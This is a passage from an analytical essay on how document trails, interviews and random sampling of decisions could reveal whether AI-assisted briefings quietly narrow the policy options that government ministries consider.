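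A false reference is fairly good evidence that someone used AI carelessly, but weak evidence about lost options. Another law firm, Fasken (2026), noted that South Africa's draft followed a policy framework from August 2024 and expected the government's direction to stay much the same after the withdrawal. If so, officials had settled the main choices before AI wrote the faulty passages. Comparing the two documents would be a good start, but the framework also dates from after ChatGPT's release, so it may not show which options officials considered before they used AI. Cases like these are also a biased sample, because officials who use AI but check their references leave no such trace.

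### What a trail can't show

The record of a decision begins with the first list of options that someone wrote down. If AI-assisted reports from abroad had already led ministry A's specialists to forget three taxes, their list would have had 12 options instead of 15, and that year's files would not show that any were missing. Files from earlier years would show the three taxes if officials used to list them, but they could not show a new idea that nobody ever had. Officials may also leave out an option because they expect a bad reaction, and if they feared an AI provider's reaction, they are unlikely to write that down.

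The reasons in the files may be incomplete or untrue, but interviews can mislead too. Ministry A's officials might sincerely say that the AI summary had picked the best five options. Hacker and Pierson warn against treating such agreement as proof of influence or of its absence, because people often come to support a policy after it is in place. They quote the political scientist David Vogel, who cautioned against "reading back" the current attitudes of business into the past. Officials who have worked from five-option summaries for three years may have come to see the other options as unrealistic, so their own papers from 2019 are a better guide to their earlier views.

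Ministries could avoid part of this problem by asking officials to write down their own options before they open an AI tool. This would take minutes and create a dated list for every decision.

A single government's records can't measure the worldwide loss of policy choice. If they show that three options were closed in one ministry's budget, that number might be typical or unusual. The records also don't cover the options that other governments dropped because of the ministry's briefings.

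### Testing what the statistics assume

Trails can still show whether the statistical designs rest on a realistic account of how AI closes options. Several of their assumptions concern events that leave a date in the files:

- *Delayed effects.* If options disappear in the first budget after adoption, a short study can detect the loss. If they disappear in the third, after the last specialist retires, methods that assume width depends only on current reliance will be misleading.
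- *Anticipation.* Minutes may show that a ministry stopped hiring analysts a year before its AI contract began. The year before adoption is then a poor baseline.
- *Staff cuts.* Personnel files can show whether a ministry bought AI because it had already lost capacity, which would make heavy users a poor match for light ones.
- *Spillovers.* A ministry that doesn't use AI may have a note saying that it dropped an option because a foreign report no longer recommended it. If the authors of that report had relied on an AI summary, the researcher would have found one route by which a common loss could spread.

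Even a few well-documented examples of the last kind would make a common effect more plausible, though they wouldn't show its size. Finding none would be evidence against a common effect only if the ministries had kept good records.

Researchers should also choose decisions at random, because the cases that reach the newspapers will show carelessness and scandal. If AI closes at least one option in a tenth of a government's decisions, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such decision. If the chat logs for half of the 30 are missing, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, only 15 decisions can be traced and the chance falls to about 79 per cent.
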